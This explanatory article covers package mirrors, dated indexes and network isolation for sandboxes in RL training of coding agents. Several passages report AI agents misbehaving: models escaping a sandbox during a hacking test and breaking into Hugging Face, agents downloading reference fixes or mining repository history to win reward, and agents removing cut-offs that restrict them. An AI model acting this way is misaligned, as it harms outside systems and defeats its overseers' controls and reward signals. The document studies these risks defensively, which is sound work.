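# Package mirrors and caching proxies as the network path for AI training rollouts

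## How a training rollout installs a package, and why it needs to

Package mirrors and caching proxies are servers that supply software packages in place of the usual public services. Companies have long used them to speed up installs, work offline, or cope with firewalls and unreliable internet connections. AI developers now also use them to train coding agents, which are language models that write, run and test code by issuing commands to a computer. Many developers train these agents in environments without general internet access. But much ordinary programming starts with installing other people's software, so many of these environments still let packages in through a mirror or proxy.

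In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rollout runs at Amazon. Each task consists of an issue (a written bug report or feature request), a repository of source code at a fixed commit, a set of tests, and a *task image*, the stored file system from which the environment starts. The model works as an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or, in some systems, a virtual machine, where it runs commands and edits files over many turns. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second sandbox started from the same image, and runs the tests there. The test result becomes the reward. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which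 describes a training framework from Huawei, uses a reward of 1 or 0. The paper counts dependency installation among the normal steps of a rollout, along with model calls, code changes and test runs.

Rewards matter only in comparison with one another. The trainer runs a group of rollouts on the same task and gives rollout *i* the advantage

Â_i = (r_i − r̄) / (std(r) + δ)

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward, std(r) is the group's standard deviation, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As Du and colleagues note, a group in which every rollout earns the same reward has advantages of zero throughout and contributes nothing to the update. So if every rollout fails a task because a package is out of reach, the compute is wasted and the model learns nothing from it. The volumes are large, too. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training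 runs in two weeks, with 11,858 alive at the peak. One install per sandbox would already mean millions of downloads.

### One install command, step by step

A *package registry* is a public service that stores and serves software packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A mirror or proxy's *upstream* is the registry it gets packages from. A *package manager* is the program that installs packages on the user's machine. Python's is pip, and JavaScript's is npm, which has the same name as its registry.

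*Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a repository named Wegent whose code imports a module called `docx`. The package that provides this module is called `python-docx`, and an earlier automated setup agent, Repo2Run, installed the wrong package. The correct command is `python3 -m pip install 'python-docx>=1.1.0'`. The table shows the steps that such a command triggers, including two that this package may skip.

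| Step | Network traffic | Foreign code that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Index lookup | Request to the registry's index | None |
| Choice of versions | More lookups, for every dependency | Sometimes, when a source package has to generate its own metadata |
| Download | Package files from the registry | None |
| Hash check | None | None |
| Build (source packages only) | Build tools from the registry, plus anything the build code fetches | The package's build code and its build tools |
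| Install script (npm and some other managers) | Anything the script fetches | The script |

The lookup is a request for the `python-docx` page of the registry's index, or catalogue. The page lists the files the maintainers have published, each with a version and a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents.

pip then chooses a version, which its documentation says is the latest one that satisfies the constraints. Since `>=1.1.0` sets no upper limit, the same command can install different software on different days. pip must also look up and choose versions of the package's dependencies, which for `python-docx` are lxml, a library for reading XML files, and a small package of typing helpers. If two requirements clash, pip goes back and tries an older release, which can mean further requests. A short command may therefore produce many lookups, mostly for packages it doesn't name.

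Next, pip downloads the package files. PyPI hosts these separately from its index, so a network rule that allows only the index host lets the lookup succeed but makes the download fail. pip then computes each file's hash and compares it with the one in the index. A match shows that the file is the one the index listed and wasn't damaged in transit, but not that its contents are safe. When a single server supplies both the index and the file, a match shows only that the two are consistent, unless the project has recorded the expected hash beforehand.

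The next step depends on the form of the package. A Python wheel is already built, so pip only has to unpack it. lxml, which contains C code, has wheels for the common platforms. On an unusual platform, or with a Python version for which nobody has published a wheel, pip falls back on the source code and has a separate program, the build backend, build it, as pip's *Build System Interface* describes. According to pip's *pyproject.toml* page, pip creates an isolated build environment, installs the build dependencies there, generates the package's metadata if necessary, and then generates a wheel. The isolated environment is a temporary directory that keeps build tools apart from the project's own packages, but it doesn't limit what the build code may do to the machine or the network. Installing the build dependencies also takes a second round of lookups and downloads, for packages that don't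 appear in the original command.

Building lxml also takes a C compiler and two system libraries, which come from the Linux distribution's package manager, with its own registry. Pan and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which installing a language-level package reveals a missing compiler, installing the compiler reveals a missing system library, and the tests may need a running service or a configuration setting once they load. Each gap becomes visible only after the previous one is filled. A sandbox that can get Python packages but not system packages can therefore get stuck partway through setup.

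An *install script* is code inside a package that runs on the installing machine during installation. Wheels have none. An npm package can carry `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts, and for most of npm's history these ran automatically, both for the package the user named and for everything it depended on. *npm's defaults are bad* (March 2026) argues against this because very few packages need to run install scripts, mostly those that compile C or C++ code. It also describes how the attacker who compromised the popular axios package used a `postinstall` script to plant malicious software. By March 2026, two rival package managers, pnpm and Bun, had stopped running such scripts by default.

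npm followed in July 2026. In GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the company, which runs npm, announced that version 12 would run a dependency's scripts only if the project had approved them, and that this would cover the native builds that npm used to start on its own whenever it found the right file in a package. The command `npm approve-scripts` records the approvals in the project's `package.json`. Version 12 also stops fetching dependencies from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows it, which closes two routes by which an install could contact hosts other than the registry. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed the release and the new defaults.

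The effect on training sandboxes is smaller than it sounds. A task image freezes its tools, so an image with an older npm still runs every script. If the image has version 12, the agent can approve the scripts itself from its shell. Any foreign code that runs has the agent's privileges in the sandbox, which can be high. Yan and colleagues report that at Amazon, model-generated code runs as root in containers that share the machine's kernel with other containers.

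### Where the need comes from

The people who prepare a task could in principle put every package it needs into the image, and many published training systems do. The hard part is identifying those packages, because repositories seldom list all their requirements.

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a project's stated requirements are enough to set it up. For active Python projects from GitHub, a fixed script followed the obvious steps of reading the configuration files, installing the right Python version and running the project's dependency manager. It set up 62 of 391 projects, or 15.9%. A similar script for Java and Kotlin set up 309 of 977. These figures probably make setup look somewhat harder than it is, because the sample excluded projects that ship their own container files and one unresolved import anywhere in the Python code counted as failure,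 but the Python success rate is still low.

Some of the reasons appear in *PIPer* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025), which studied the setup scripts that GPT-4o wrote for 40 repositories. In a quarter of the repositories, the scripts missed packages that the code used but no configuration file listed. In 22.5%, they missed optional development packages such as test tools and linters, which check code for style and common errors. In 7.5%, they failed because of conflicting version requirements. The missing development packages are the most directly relevant to rollouts. An agent that has just changed some code will normally try to run the tests, and if the test runner is missing, the natural next command is to install it.

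Version conflicts can be hard to resolve. *SetupX* (2026), a study of whether agents learn from failed setups, describes a project named acme with optional parts that rely on the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and JAX. The versions have to match so closely that the agent failed after several attempts. *DeployBench* (2026) also finds that setup is still a bottleneck, and attributes this to system libraries and graphics-card drivers as well as Python packages.

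Other tasks ask for a feature that relies on a library the project has never used, so the repository doesn't show which package to install. The agent has to pick one, install it, and write code against it. In Amazon's grading design, the patch carries changes to files in the repository, and the grading sandbox starts from the original image. A library the agent installed during the rollout will therefore be missing when the tests run, unless the image or the grading procedure supplies it. The agent may then get no reward, even though the install worked.

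### When setting up the environment is the task

Some tasks test the install itself. The agent gets a repository and a nearly empty machine, and it succeeds if the project runs at the end.

*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) is an early benchmark of this kind, with 93 tasks that start from a bare Linux sandbox and cover seven language ecosystems and five database engines. The agent installs packages, resolves version conflicts, and in some tasks sets up databases or background services. A fixed command then checks whether the result works. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved between 38.9% and 57.4% of the repository-setup tasks, depending on the model behind it. Arora and colleagues counted 38% to 89% of its actions as unnecessary compared with what a competent human would have done, and in this setting an unnecessary action is often another package request.

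Scores have risen a good deal since. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, built a system that divides setup into stages, saves a checkpoint after each, and returns to an earlier checkpoint when a later stage fails. With GPT-5.4, it solved 90.7% of SetupBench's 54 repository tasks in at least one of three independent runs. The individual runs scored 68.5%, 75.9% and 74.1%. For training, the single-run scores matter more, because each rollout gets its own reward. Li and colleagues also found that installing the project's dependencies was the largest stage on all four benchmarks they used, averaging 18 to 42 commands. Together with preparing test tools, it accounted for 65% to 94% of the repairs.

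EnvBench, the benchmark that grew out of the script experiment above, keeps the projects that the fixed scripts could not handle, 329 in Python and 665 in Java or Kotlin. A Python project is checked by a program that reads the code and reports imports it cannot resolve, and a Java or Kotlin project by whether it compiles. The best system in the original study, GPT-4o with access to a shell, configured 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the others. Half a year later, in the comparison by Kovrigin and colleagues, GPT-5 configured 43 of the 329 Python projects with five attempts at each, and an average of 25 with a single attempt. It had to write the whole script without seeing any error messages, which is a severe handicap, so its results are a poor guide to what an agent with a terminal can do now.

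Two later benchmarks come closer to that. RATBench has more than 2,500 repositories in five languages, and its Python score is the share of a project's verified unit tests that pass in the finished environment. For JavaScript and TypeScript, it checks whether the install command finishes without an error. *RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark alongside an agent that scored 63.2% on Python. Pan and colleagues drew 200 Python repositories from RATBench and EnvBench, favouring those that a screening agent could not configure within ten steps. Their system built a working environment for 81.0% of them, against 71.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. On the stricter measure, the share of tests that pass, their system scored 59.3% and the best competitor 50.3%. These percentages are not comparable with EnvBench's, because EnvBench checks whether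 imports resolve rather than whether tests pass, and each group chose its repositories differently. Still, on this evidence agents in 2026 can set up most difficult Python projects, but fail on enough of them to make the skill worth training.

Kovrigin and colleagues trained a model to write setup scripts without installing any packages during reinforcement learning. Scoring a script properly means running it in a container, with all its downloads, for every rollout, which is awkward at scale; they cite recent training work that ran up to 512 containers in parallel. Instead, they had a second model, GPT-4.1, read each script and predict whether it would run without error and how many imports would remain unresolved. A missing script scored −1, a script with a predicted error scored 0, and any other scored 1 minus a hundredth of the predicted number of unresolved imports, with a floor of 0.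 Together with a first stage in which the model imitated scripts from a larger one, this raised Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 8 solved projects to 27 in five attempts. But the scores depend on how accurate the predictions are, and Kovrigin and colleagues expect that feedback from real execution would train the model better. Real execution would require a source of packages for the containers.

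### Three ways to supply packages

The oldest approach is to install everything before the rollout starts. Whoever prepares the task works out what it needs, installs it while the network is open, and saves the result as the task image. The agent then works from what is on the disk. A variant leaves packages on the disk uninstalled. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* describes how to download or pre-build a project's requirements into a local directory and point pip at that directory instead of PyPI. Either way, the rollout needs no *egress*, or network traffic that leaves the sandbox.

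A *mirror* is a copy of all or part of a registry, made in advance, that a package manager can use in place of the original. The agent runs its usual install command, and the lookup and the download both go to the local copy. A PyPI mirror can consist of plain files, so an ordinary web server can serve it. Huang and colleagues configure local mirrors in each container that their setup agent uses. A *dated snapshot* is a mirror, or a filtered index in front of one, that shows only what the registry held on a chosen date. It affects the first two steps of the install. pip still takes the latest version that fits, but only from those available on that date, so it selects the same version each time the command runs.

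A *caching proxy* starts out empty. When an agent's sandbox requests a package, the proxy fetches it from upstream, passes it on, and keeps a copy for later requests, so its contents depend on what agents request. The Python Packaging User Guide describes this kind of proxy as a private index that turns to public indexes for packages it doesn't have. The proxy is connected to the internet, but the sandbox is not. JFrog's package-repository software, Artifactory, can work this way. OpenAI was using it as the package proxy in its research environment at the time of its July 2026 security incident.

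All three are usually used with an *allowlist*, a list of the only network destinations a sandbox may reach. The list can be empty for a fully prepared image, but a mirror or proxy needs one entry, the server's address.

Whichever way an operator picks, it has to serve two aims. The first is that the agent can reach a correct solution and that this solution earns the reward. Closing the network can break this without anyone noticing. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference patches, the known correct solutions to a set of benchmark tasks, under different conditions, and 11 of them (2.2%) received a different verdict when the sandbox blocked outbound traffic. That figure covers every use that tests make of the network, including package downloads. Before training starts, the same group now checks under the job's own network settings that each task's reference patch passes and an empty patch fails.

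The other aim is to keep an agent's mistakes from reaching outside systems. An agent trying to get its tests to pass may run any command that looks promising, and on an open network some of those commands would reach other people's servers. Here, too, the declared setting can differ from the real one. In a live check at Amazon, Yan and colleagues found that all six sandboxes they examined with the label "egress-denied" could reach the internet, because the component that installed the blocking rules was missing from the standard version of the software. The service now refuses to accept the label unless it also installs the rules.

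## The case for installing everything before the rollout starts

The surest way to keep an agent's mistakes from affecting other people's systems is to give its sandbox no route to them. If the task image already holds every package the task needs, the operator can block all egress. A command that would have overloaded or damaged a remote server then fails, and the operator doesn't have to predict which commands the agent will try. With a mirror or a proxy, the agent can still reach at least one server, and someone has to make sure that the agent can't misuse that server or get through it.

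Outside specialists made this argument after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox during an internal test of their hacking ability and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that builds machine learning tools. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at a unit of the security company Sophos, called the sandbox insufficient for the model and said such a test should be "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology blamed the escape on OpenAI being "maybe a little sloppy" with its evaluations. Both were talking about a test that prompts models to attempt advanced attacks with the usual safeguards off. Ordinary coding rollouts are much less dangerous but far more numerous, and a rare mistake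 has many chances to happen across Amazon's 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks.

Strictly, an air gap means that no network connection exists. The training systems described below instead run on networked machines and use rules to block traffic.

Closing the network also makes results easier to repeat. If two rollouts of the same task install different versions of a library, part of the difference in their rewards may come from the library. A stored image rules this out, as long as every sandbox starts from the same one. Yan and colleagues therefore refer to images by digest, a hash of the contents, rather than by tag, a label that someone can later move to a different image.

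The same reasoning applies to grading. Du and colleagues list six ways in which their rewards stopped reflecting the agent's work, and one was a grader that needed the network. They responded by packaging everything that grading requires. Median verification took longer with the packaged tools (3.81 seconds, compared with 2.72 without), and the team keeps them only because they make rewards reproducible.

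Installing everything first also lets the network be closed during the rollout, which keeps agents from downloading the answer. This matters for tasks taken from public repositories, because the correct fix is usually on the internet. Before Du and colleagues added their defences, they recorded agents downloading the reference fix at a rate of 1.9%. Rewarding those rollouts trains the model to look for the answer. Agents also found fixes in the repository's own history, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. Closing the network doesn't prevent that, so it needed a separate defence.

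### How three training systems do it

Huawei's LEGO-RL framework starts a fresh sandbox for each attempt. The task image contains the repository and the packages its tests need. Many tasks share the same agent program and grading tools, so the framework attaches these to the sandbox as read-only files instead of installing them each time. If a task has no prebuilt image, the framework builds one from pinned versions. If the build fails, it stops at the first error and records a setup failure, so the model doesn't get a zero for a task it never got to attempt.

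A *sidecar*, a companion process that runs next to the sandbox with privileges the agent lacks, enforces the network limits. It can apply different rules to different phases of the attempt, and the agent can't change them. LEGO-RL runs the agent program inside the sandbox, so the rules must leave one path open for the program's calls to the model.

Sandman, Amazon's service, avoids this by keeping the agent program outside the sandbox. Worker processes elsewhere on the cluster send commands to a small server inside the sandbox, which only has to reply. Network rules can then block all outgoing traffic except replies and traffic that stays within the sandbox. Short-lived containers install these rules before the sandbox starts, using a network privilege the sandbox lacks. The rules also block the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can get credentials. With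 the outbound rules and a matching set for inbound traffic, median creation time rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

The inbound rules were added later, after a live check showed that an unrelated container on the same cluster could run commands inside sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked. Anyone with that access to a grading sandbox could have changed its files and therefore the reward. Each sandbox now requires its own token. Yan and colleagues measured 122 production runs across four campaigns, but they blocked outbound traffic on every sandbox only in the last two campaigns, which included 74 of the runs.

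Sandman's separate grading sandbox also suits a closed design, because the stored image alone determines which packages the tests see.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does without container images. For each task, the system creates a Python virtual environment (a directory holding one project's packages), fetches the repository, installs its dependencies, checks that the known correct patch passes the tests, and packs the result into a compressed archive. A typical environment takes about 100 MB because all tasks share a few copies of the Python interpreter. When a rollout starts, the system unpacks the archive into a private directory and confines the agent there with two Linux features. A mount namespace gives the agent's processes their own view of the file system, and `chroot` makes the private directory look like its root.

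The lighter environments don't seem to hurt training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked GitHub issues, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 5.2% to 8.6% when trained in containers and from 5.8% to 9.2% when trained in the cached environments. But Yuan and colleagues warn that the cached environments provide weaker isolation than containers and are less suitable for untrusted or potentially malicious code. Code written by a model in training is hard to trust, so an operator who closes the network mainly for safety would want the cached packages inside a stronger sandbox.

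### What it costs

Storage is the most obvious cost of preparing images. The figures below come from the comparison by Yuan and colleagues.

| Task set | Tasks | Repositories | Form of storage | Total | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 11 | One image per task | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | One image per task | 605 GB | 1.21 GB |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | Cached environments | 89 GB | 178 MB |
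| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 128 | Shared images | 295 GB | 5.9 MB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 128 | Cached environments | 13.5 GB | 0.27 MB |
| SWE-Mirror | 60,000 | 40 | Shared images | 100 GB | 1.6 MB |

Most of the saving comes from tasks sharing an image. SWE-smith creates 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories by planting bugs in them, and many of those tasks can use the same image. Sharing helps much less if the developer wants variety, since each new repository needs its own environment. Even so, at 1.21 GB each, images for 10,000 repositories would take about 12 TB, which looks manageable for a company that trains on hundreds of GPUs.

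Moving the images to the machines that run the sandboxes is harder. Yan and colleagues measured a median creation time of 17.4 seconds when a machine had to fetch the image and 4.1 seconds when the image was already on its disk. Slow fetches can also leave tasks ungraded. In a preliminary check with a 120-second time limit that included the fetch, nine of 280 tasks got no grading verdict.

One remedy is to fetch only the parts of an image that the sandbox reads. Du and colleagues tried this on 100 images from SWE-bench Verified. Network traffic fell from 21.6 GB to 1.59 GB, disk writes fell from 65.6 GB to 5.29 GB, and the median cold start fell from 2.66 seconds to 1.57. Apparently, most of an image goes unused. However, the first read of each file is slower, and Yan and colleagues decided against the method because it requires extra software on every machine.

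Starting a rollout from a stored image is much faster than installing everything at the start. In Du and colleagues' test on 50 tasks, a sandbox with a prebuilt image was ready in a median of 1.04 seconds, compared with 36.2 seconds when it had to run the build instructions first. Yuan and colleagues' cached environments took about 24 seconds to prepare, compared with 89 seconds for their containers. With 256 environments on one machine, the times were 116 and 124 seconds, which they attribute to contention for disk and processor. The advantage returned when they spread the same load over two machines.

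These differences matter less than they seem to, because rollouts are long. Across 3,699 training attempts with one agent program, Du and colleagues found that sandbox setup took an average of 21.6 seconds out of 920, or 2.3%, although the slowest 1% of setups took more than 275 seconds. Yan and colleagues kept sandboxes for grading already running, which cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. However, the runs reserved about two and a half times as much processor time, and steady training showed no clear speedup.

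Failed starts are a bigger problem. In the first three Amazon campaigns, an estimated 99.73%, 96.98% and 91.16% of agent-session starts avoided a sandbox failure. In the fourth, only 69.5% of starts obtained a sandbox. But hardly any of these failures are a reason to avoid stored images. In the third campaign, 99.5% of the failures came from the cluster services that check each new container before it can start, and a sandbox that gets its packages from a proxy has to pass the same checks. In the fourth, 12 of 39 runs hit similar incidents and retried repeatedly, while the other 27 got a sandbox for 99.7% of their starts.

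Installing everything in advance removes the rollout's dependence on package registries but leaves it dependent on the image store. In an earlier Amazon project, a base image expired from its registry, and no sandbox could start until the team rebuilt it. An operator can at least control how long its own store keeps images.

Setup failures can also look like a model getting worse. In one LEGO-RL run, the validation reward dropped from 0.556 to 0.150 because of task setup failures. Only 60 of 172 attempts had reached grading.

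### Switching the network off in the task format

Many developers use tasks that other people wrote, so it matters whether a task's author can close its network. Harbor, an open framework for running agents on such tasks, lets the author do this. A Harbor task consists of an instruction, a container environment and a test script, and Harbor gives Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified as examples of benchmarks in this form. According to Harbor's *Network Policy*, the author chooses between public access, no network and an allowlist in the task's configuration file. The author can choose differently for the environment as a whole, the agent and the *verifier*, the program that grades the result. The agent's setting applies while the agent works but not while Harbor sets the agent up.

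In the example that accompanies these rules, the verifier has no network and the agent may reach only `pypi.org` and OpenAI's model service. The model service is allowed for the same reason as LEGO-RL's open path. Allowlists are easy to get wrong. Taken literally, this one omits the separate host for PyPI's package files, so pip could look up a package but not download it. An author who chooses no network avoids this kind of error.

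Harbor also supports grading in a separate sandbox, much as Amazon does. The grader can then access only the files that the task copies over, and not, for example, a database that the agent left running. Harbor recommends building the grader's dependencies into the grader image to avoid flaky installs.

A setting in a file has no effect until the software that runs the task enforces it. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open training tools, has a library that runs Harbor tasks, and an earlier version of its documentation listed no-network mode as a missing feature. In the newer version, the library applies the network policy from just before the agent starts until scoring ends, and trusted setup stays online. Defaults also matter, because a task's author may forget to restrict the network. According to *sandbox network isolation*, from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities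 of AI models, a task with a single service on its evaluation platform runs in a mode called "lockdown" unless its author sets a network.

### The objections

Installing everything in advance doesn't work for tasks meant to teach installation, and the benchmarks described earlier suggest that agents still fail at setup often enough to make it worth training. Putting the packages on disk without installing them trains part of the skill, since the agent still has to work out what the project needs and run the commands. But the directory holds only the packages someone chose to include, so an agent that requests the wrong one gets an error at once. On the real PyPI, the wrong package often installs without an error and causes trouble later. Learning to notice that probably takes a fuller copy of the registry. A better solution is to give these tasks their own network rules. Harbor sets its network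 policy per task, so a few setup tasks don't require an open network for all the others.

Unforeseen packages are a problem even in ordinary bug-fixing tasks. For these tasks, a good way to test a closed design is to run the known correct patch with the network blocked. If the patch passes, at least one solution needs no further packages. Yan and colleagues report that their check, which also confirms that an empty patch fails, takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. In one experiment, it removed three of 89 training tasks, only one of them because of the blocked network.

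The check doesn't cover other solutions. An agent might want a library that the reference patch doesn't use, or a debugging tool that the image lacks. Where grading happens in a fresh sandbox, an extra library wouldn't count towards the reward, so the agent mainly loses convenience while it works. That still matters, since a good debugging tool may determine whether it finds the bug. I expect the loss to be small for most bug-fixing tasks, though it wasn't measured for any of the three systems.

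The objection that gets stronger with scale is the labour of building images. SWE-Gym configured dependencies by hand for 2,400 tasks from 11 repositories, and nobody will do that for thousands of repositories. Agents can now do much of this work, as the setup systems described earlier show, and they need to succeed only once per environment. These agents need network access, so some of the risk moves to the build stage. But the operator has far fewer sessions to supervise there than in training, and no reward is training the model to try harder each time.

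Installing everything beforehand still biases which tasks survive. Of 50,000 SWE-smith tasks, Yuan and colleagues kept only the roughly 20,000 that passed after the default install commands. They note that the dropped tasks only needed more setup or checking. Even for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they had to adjust some commands by hand, leave out some tests, and count nine tasks with unexplained failures as passed. Their environments hold only Python packages, so container images should do better.

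The losses in LEGO-RL were smaller. Of the 22,806 tasks that survived a first rule-based filter, 21,681 also passed the build and grading checks, a loss of about 5%. Du and colleagues then kept only tasks that a screening model solved in one, two or three of four attempts, which left 2,699. This last step may hide some losses, because it removes tasks made impossible by a missing package along with tasks that are too hard, without distinguishing between them.

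The last objection is that a model trained this way never practises what users will ask of it, such as adding a dependency, dealing with a version conflict and noticing when a download has failed. LEGO-RL raised its model from 64.0% to 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified with one agent program, but that benchmark also supplies a prepared environment, so the gain doesn't show whether the model is weak at installing packages. Training tasks can be narrowed in a similar way outside bug-fixing. *ClawGym* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) built training tasks for personal-assistant agents from about 30,000 published skills and kept 16,000, dropping some because they needed credentials the team didn't have.

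Some products work the same way, however, which narrows the gap between training and use. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, cloud tasks in Codex, the company's coding agent, run their setup scripts with full internet access. Access is then off by default while the agent works, because of risks such as malware, leaked secrets and hostile instructions hidden in web pages. A model trained in closed sandboxes has practised for that setting. Users can turn access on, though, and an agent that runs in a developer's own terminal usually has whatever access the terminal has. For those uses the model needs some practice installing from something that behaves like a real registry.

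## The case for a mirror fixed to a date

A mirror lets an agent practise ordinary package installs without internet access. Requests go to a server in the developer's own network, which needs no connection to PyPI during rollouts if it only returns stored files. Fixing the mirror to a date makes the installs repeatable and hides later releases, some of which would break the agent's tests or contain the answer to its task.

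### How a static mirror works

Mirrors of PyPI are much older than coding agents. Ziadé and von Löwis (2009), in *PEP 381*, one of the proposals Python developers use to agree on changes, designed a network of public mirrors because PyPI, which then had just over 6,000 projects, had become a single point of failure. Under their protocol, a mirror checks PyPI for changes since its last update and fetches only the changed packages. It must also delete any package that PyPI has deleted.

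A hash served by the same mirror as the file doesn't protect against tampering with that mirror, so under the proposal PyPI would sign each index page with its own key. The installer would get the public key from PyPI, verify the page's signature, and then check each file against the hash on the page. Public mirrors became less necessary in May 2013, when PyPI began using a commercial network of caching servers, and the proposal is now marked "Withdrawn". A developer who installs from its own mirror today has to trust whoever runs it, which is reasonable if the developer runs it.

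Bandersnatch, an open-source program that mirrors PyPI, still uses the copying method. According to its *Mirror Configuration* documentation, it writes a folder for each project, with index pages in HTML and JSON, and stores each package file under a path derived from the file's checksum. The links between pages and files are relative, so the whole tree works from any address. To check whether a stored file still matches PyPI's, bandersnatch compares SHA-256 hashes by default, which is slower but more reliable than comparing file sizes and dates.

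Bandersnatch also lists every file that changed in its latest run, so an operator can update a mirror on a machine that has never been online by copying just those files to an external drive and carrying them over.

Bandersnatch can filter by project name, version, platform and total size, and it can restrict the mirror to the packages in a requirements file. But its *Mirror filtering* lists no filter for a cut-off date. The simplest way to fix the date is to run the copy only once, which gives a snapshot of that day but can't give one of an earlier date, such as a day in 2021.

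### Hiding everything after a date

To match a past date, an operator can keep the full index and hide files uploaded after that date. PyPI supplies an upload time for every file, so either the package manager or a server in front of the index can filter out the later ones.

The pip team added this option in version 26.0, released on 30 January 2026. *What's new in pip 26.0* (ichard26, 2026) describes its typical use, on a project several years old that no longer installs because it has no lockfile, a record of the exact version of every package. The user sets the cut-off to the last date on which the install worked. In the example, with a cut-off in March 2024, pip installs version 24.3.0 of black, a code formatter, and five dependencies from the same period.

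uv, a faster alternative to pip from the company Astral, had a similar option first, and npm has one too.

| Package manager | Option for a fixed date | Treatment of the date itself | Option for a waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` | Excludes files from that day | The same option with a number of days |
| uv | `--exclude-newer` | Includes files from that day | The same option with a duration |
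| npm | `before` | Includes versions available on or before the date | `min-release-age`, in days |

Small differences between these options can make installs unrepeatable. Given only a date, pip and uv both use the machine's time zone, so two sandboxes set to different time zones could install different files. A full timestamp with a time zone avoids this. According to Astral's documentation, uv also checks each file's upload time separately. If a maintainer added a wheel weeks after the original release, a cut-off between the two dates leaves only the source package, and uv has to build it.

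The date options in pip and uv also depend on the server, because both tools read upload times from the JSON version of the index. uv treats a file without an upload time as unavailable. According to *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip* (Choy, 2026), Artifactory provides these times only when its JSON format is switched on. A date option that works on a laptop can therefore fail behind a company's package server.

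Filtering on the server is safer for training. The agent controls its own shell, and uv allows exceptions for single packages and whole indexes, so an agent trying to fix a failed install might remove the cut-off. StableBuild's *PyPI mirror* describes a commercial service that filters on the server and takes the date from the web address. The service has copied PyPI's whole index every day since 21 September 2023 and calculates the index for earlier dates. It stores a package file only when a customer first requests it or when PyPI deletes it. An agent could also edit a date in an address, so a developer building something similar should assign the date to the sandbox.

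A copy of PyPI frozen on a given date keeps everything the index had that day, while a date filter over today's index loses whatever maintainers have deleted since. StableBuild gives the example of Google removing some versions of jaxlib, the compiled part of the JAX library. A project that needs one of those versions could still install it from a copy made before the removal, but not through the filter.

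### An old project against two indexes

Suppose a small Python project last changed on 1 June 2021. Its requirements file lists `numpy`, the usual numerical library, without a version. One function uses `np.float`, an old alias for Python's built-in `float` type. The task image has Python 3.9, and the agent has to fix an unrelated bug.

With today's index, pip chooses NumPy 2.0.2, the newest release that supports Python 3.9. NumPy deprecated the alias in version 1.20 and removed it in version 1.24, released in December 2022. Any test that calls the function now fails, even if the agent has fixed the bug.

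With the index cut off at 1 June 2021, pip installs NumPy 1.20.3, released that May. The alias still works but triggers a warning, and the tests pass.

The cut-off works here only because the image's Python version also fits the period. Python 3.13 didn't exist in 2021, so NumPy 1.20.3 has no wheel for it, and pip would have to try building the old source code. StableBuild's own example has a similar limit. It installs an October 2020 revision of ImageAI, an image-recognition library, by setting the date to the day the revision was published. The revision's original install instructions no longer work. The company tested this with Python 3.8 on an x86 processor, and notes that TensorFlow had no wheels for 64-bit ARM processors then.

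Pinning only the packages a project names does not fully prevent breakage. StableBuild gives the example of onnx 1.14.0, a library for exchanging machine-learning models. It accepts any version of NumPy and any version of the data-format library protobuf from 3.20.2 onwards, so a project that pins onnx can still break when either of them changes. A lockfile pins these dependencies too, but when someone adds a package, the package manager has to work out the versions again, and with today's index it may upgrade something the old code depends on. With a dated index, the new package comes from the same period as the rest, which is an advantage over a prepared image.

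The longer the gap, the more can go wrong. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 8.2 million package versions on PyPI, up from 2.8 million in 2021. Ignoring deletions, about two thirds of the versions pip can now choose from were released after the 2021 count.

uv's developers ran into this in their own tests. According to uv's *Use a mirror with upload timestamps for PyTorch*, many of the tests involving PyTorch, a machine-learning library, failed on old versions of uv because the contents of PyTorch's package index had drifted. The developers built their own mirror with upload times so that the date option would work. They had to set those times to the day they built the mirror, which changed some test results. These were ordinary software tests rather than training tasks, but a rollout graded by such tests would fail for the same reason.

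In training, drift can look like the model getting worse, as the setup failures at Huawei did. If a new release breaks a task halfway through a run, every later rollout of that task fails, and the average reward drops.

### When a later release contains the answer

Many coding tasks come from the repositories of published packages. SWE-bench Verified, for example, includes tasks from Django and scikit-learn, which both publish releases on PyPI. A task starts from the code just before a fix, and the project later publishes a release that contains the fix. An agent with access to today's PyPI can download that release and copy the changed lines.

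It can also happen by accident. If the agent installs a debugging plugin that requires a newer version of the package under repair, pip replaces the local copy with the published release. The tests may then pass because they run the released code, and the agent may believe that its patch worked. A separate grading sandbox, like Amazon's, would apply the patch to the original code and find the error. If grading takes place in the same sandbox, the agent could be rewarded for a patch that doesn't work.

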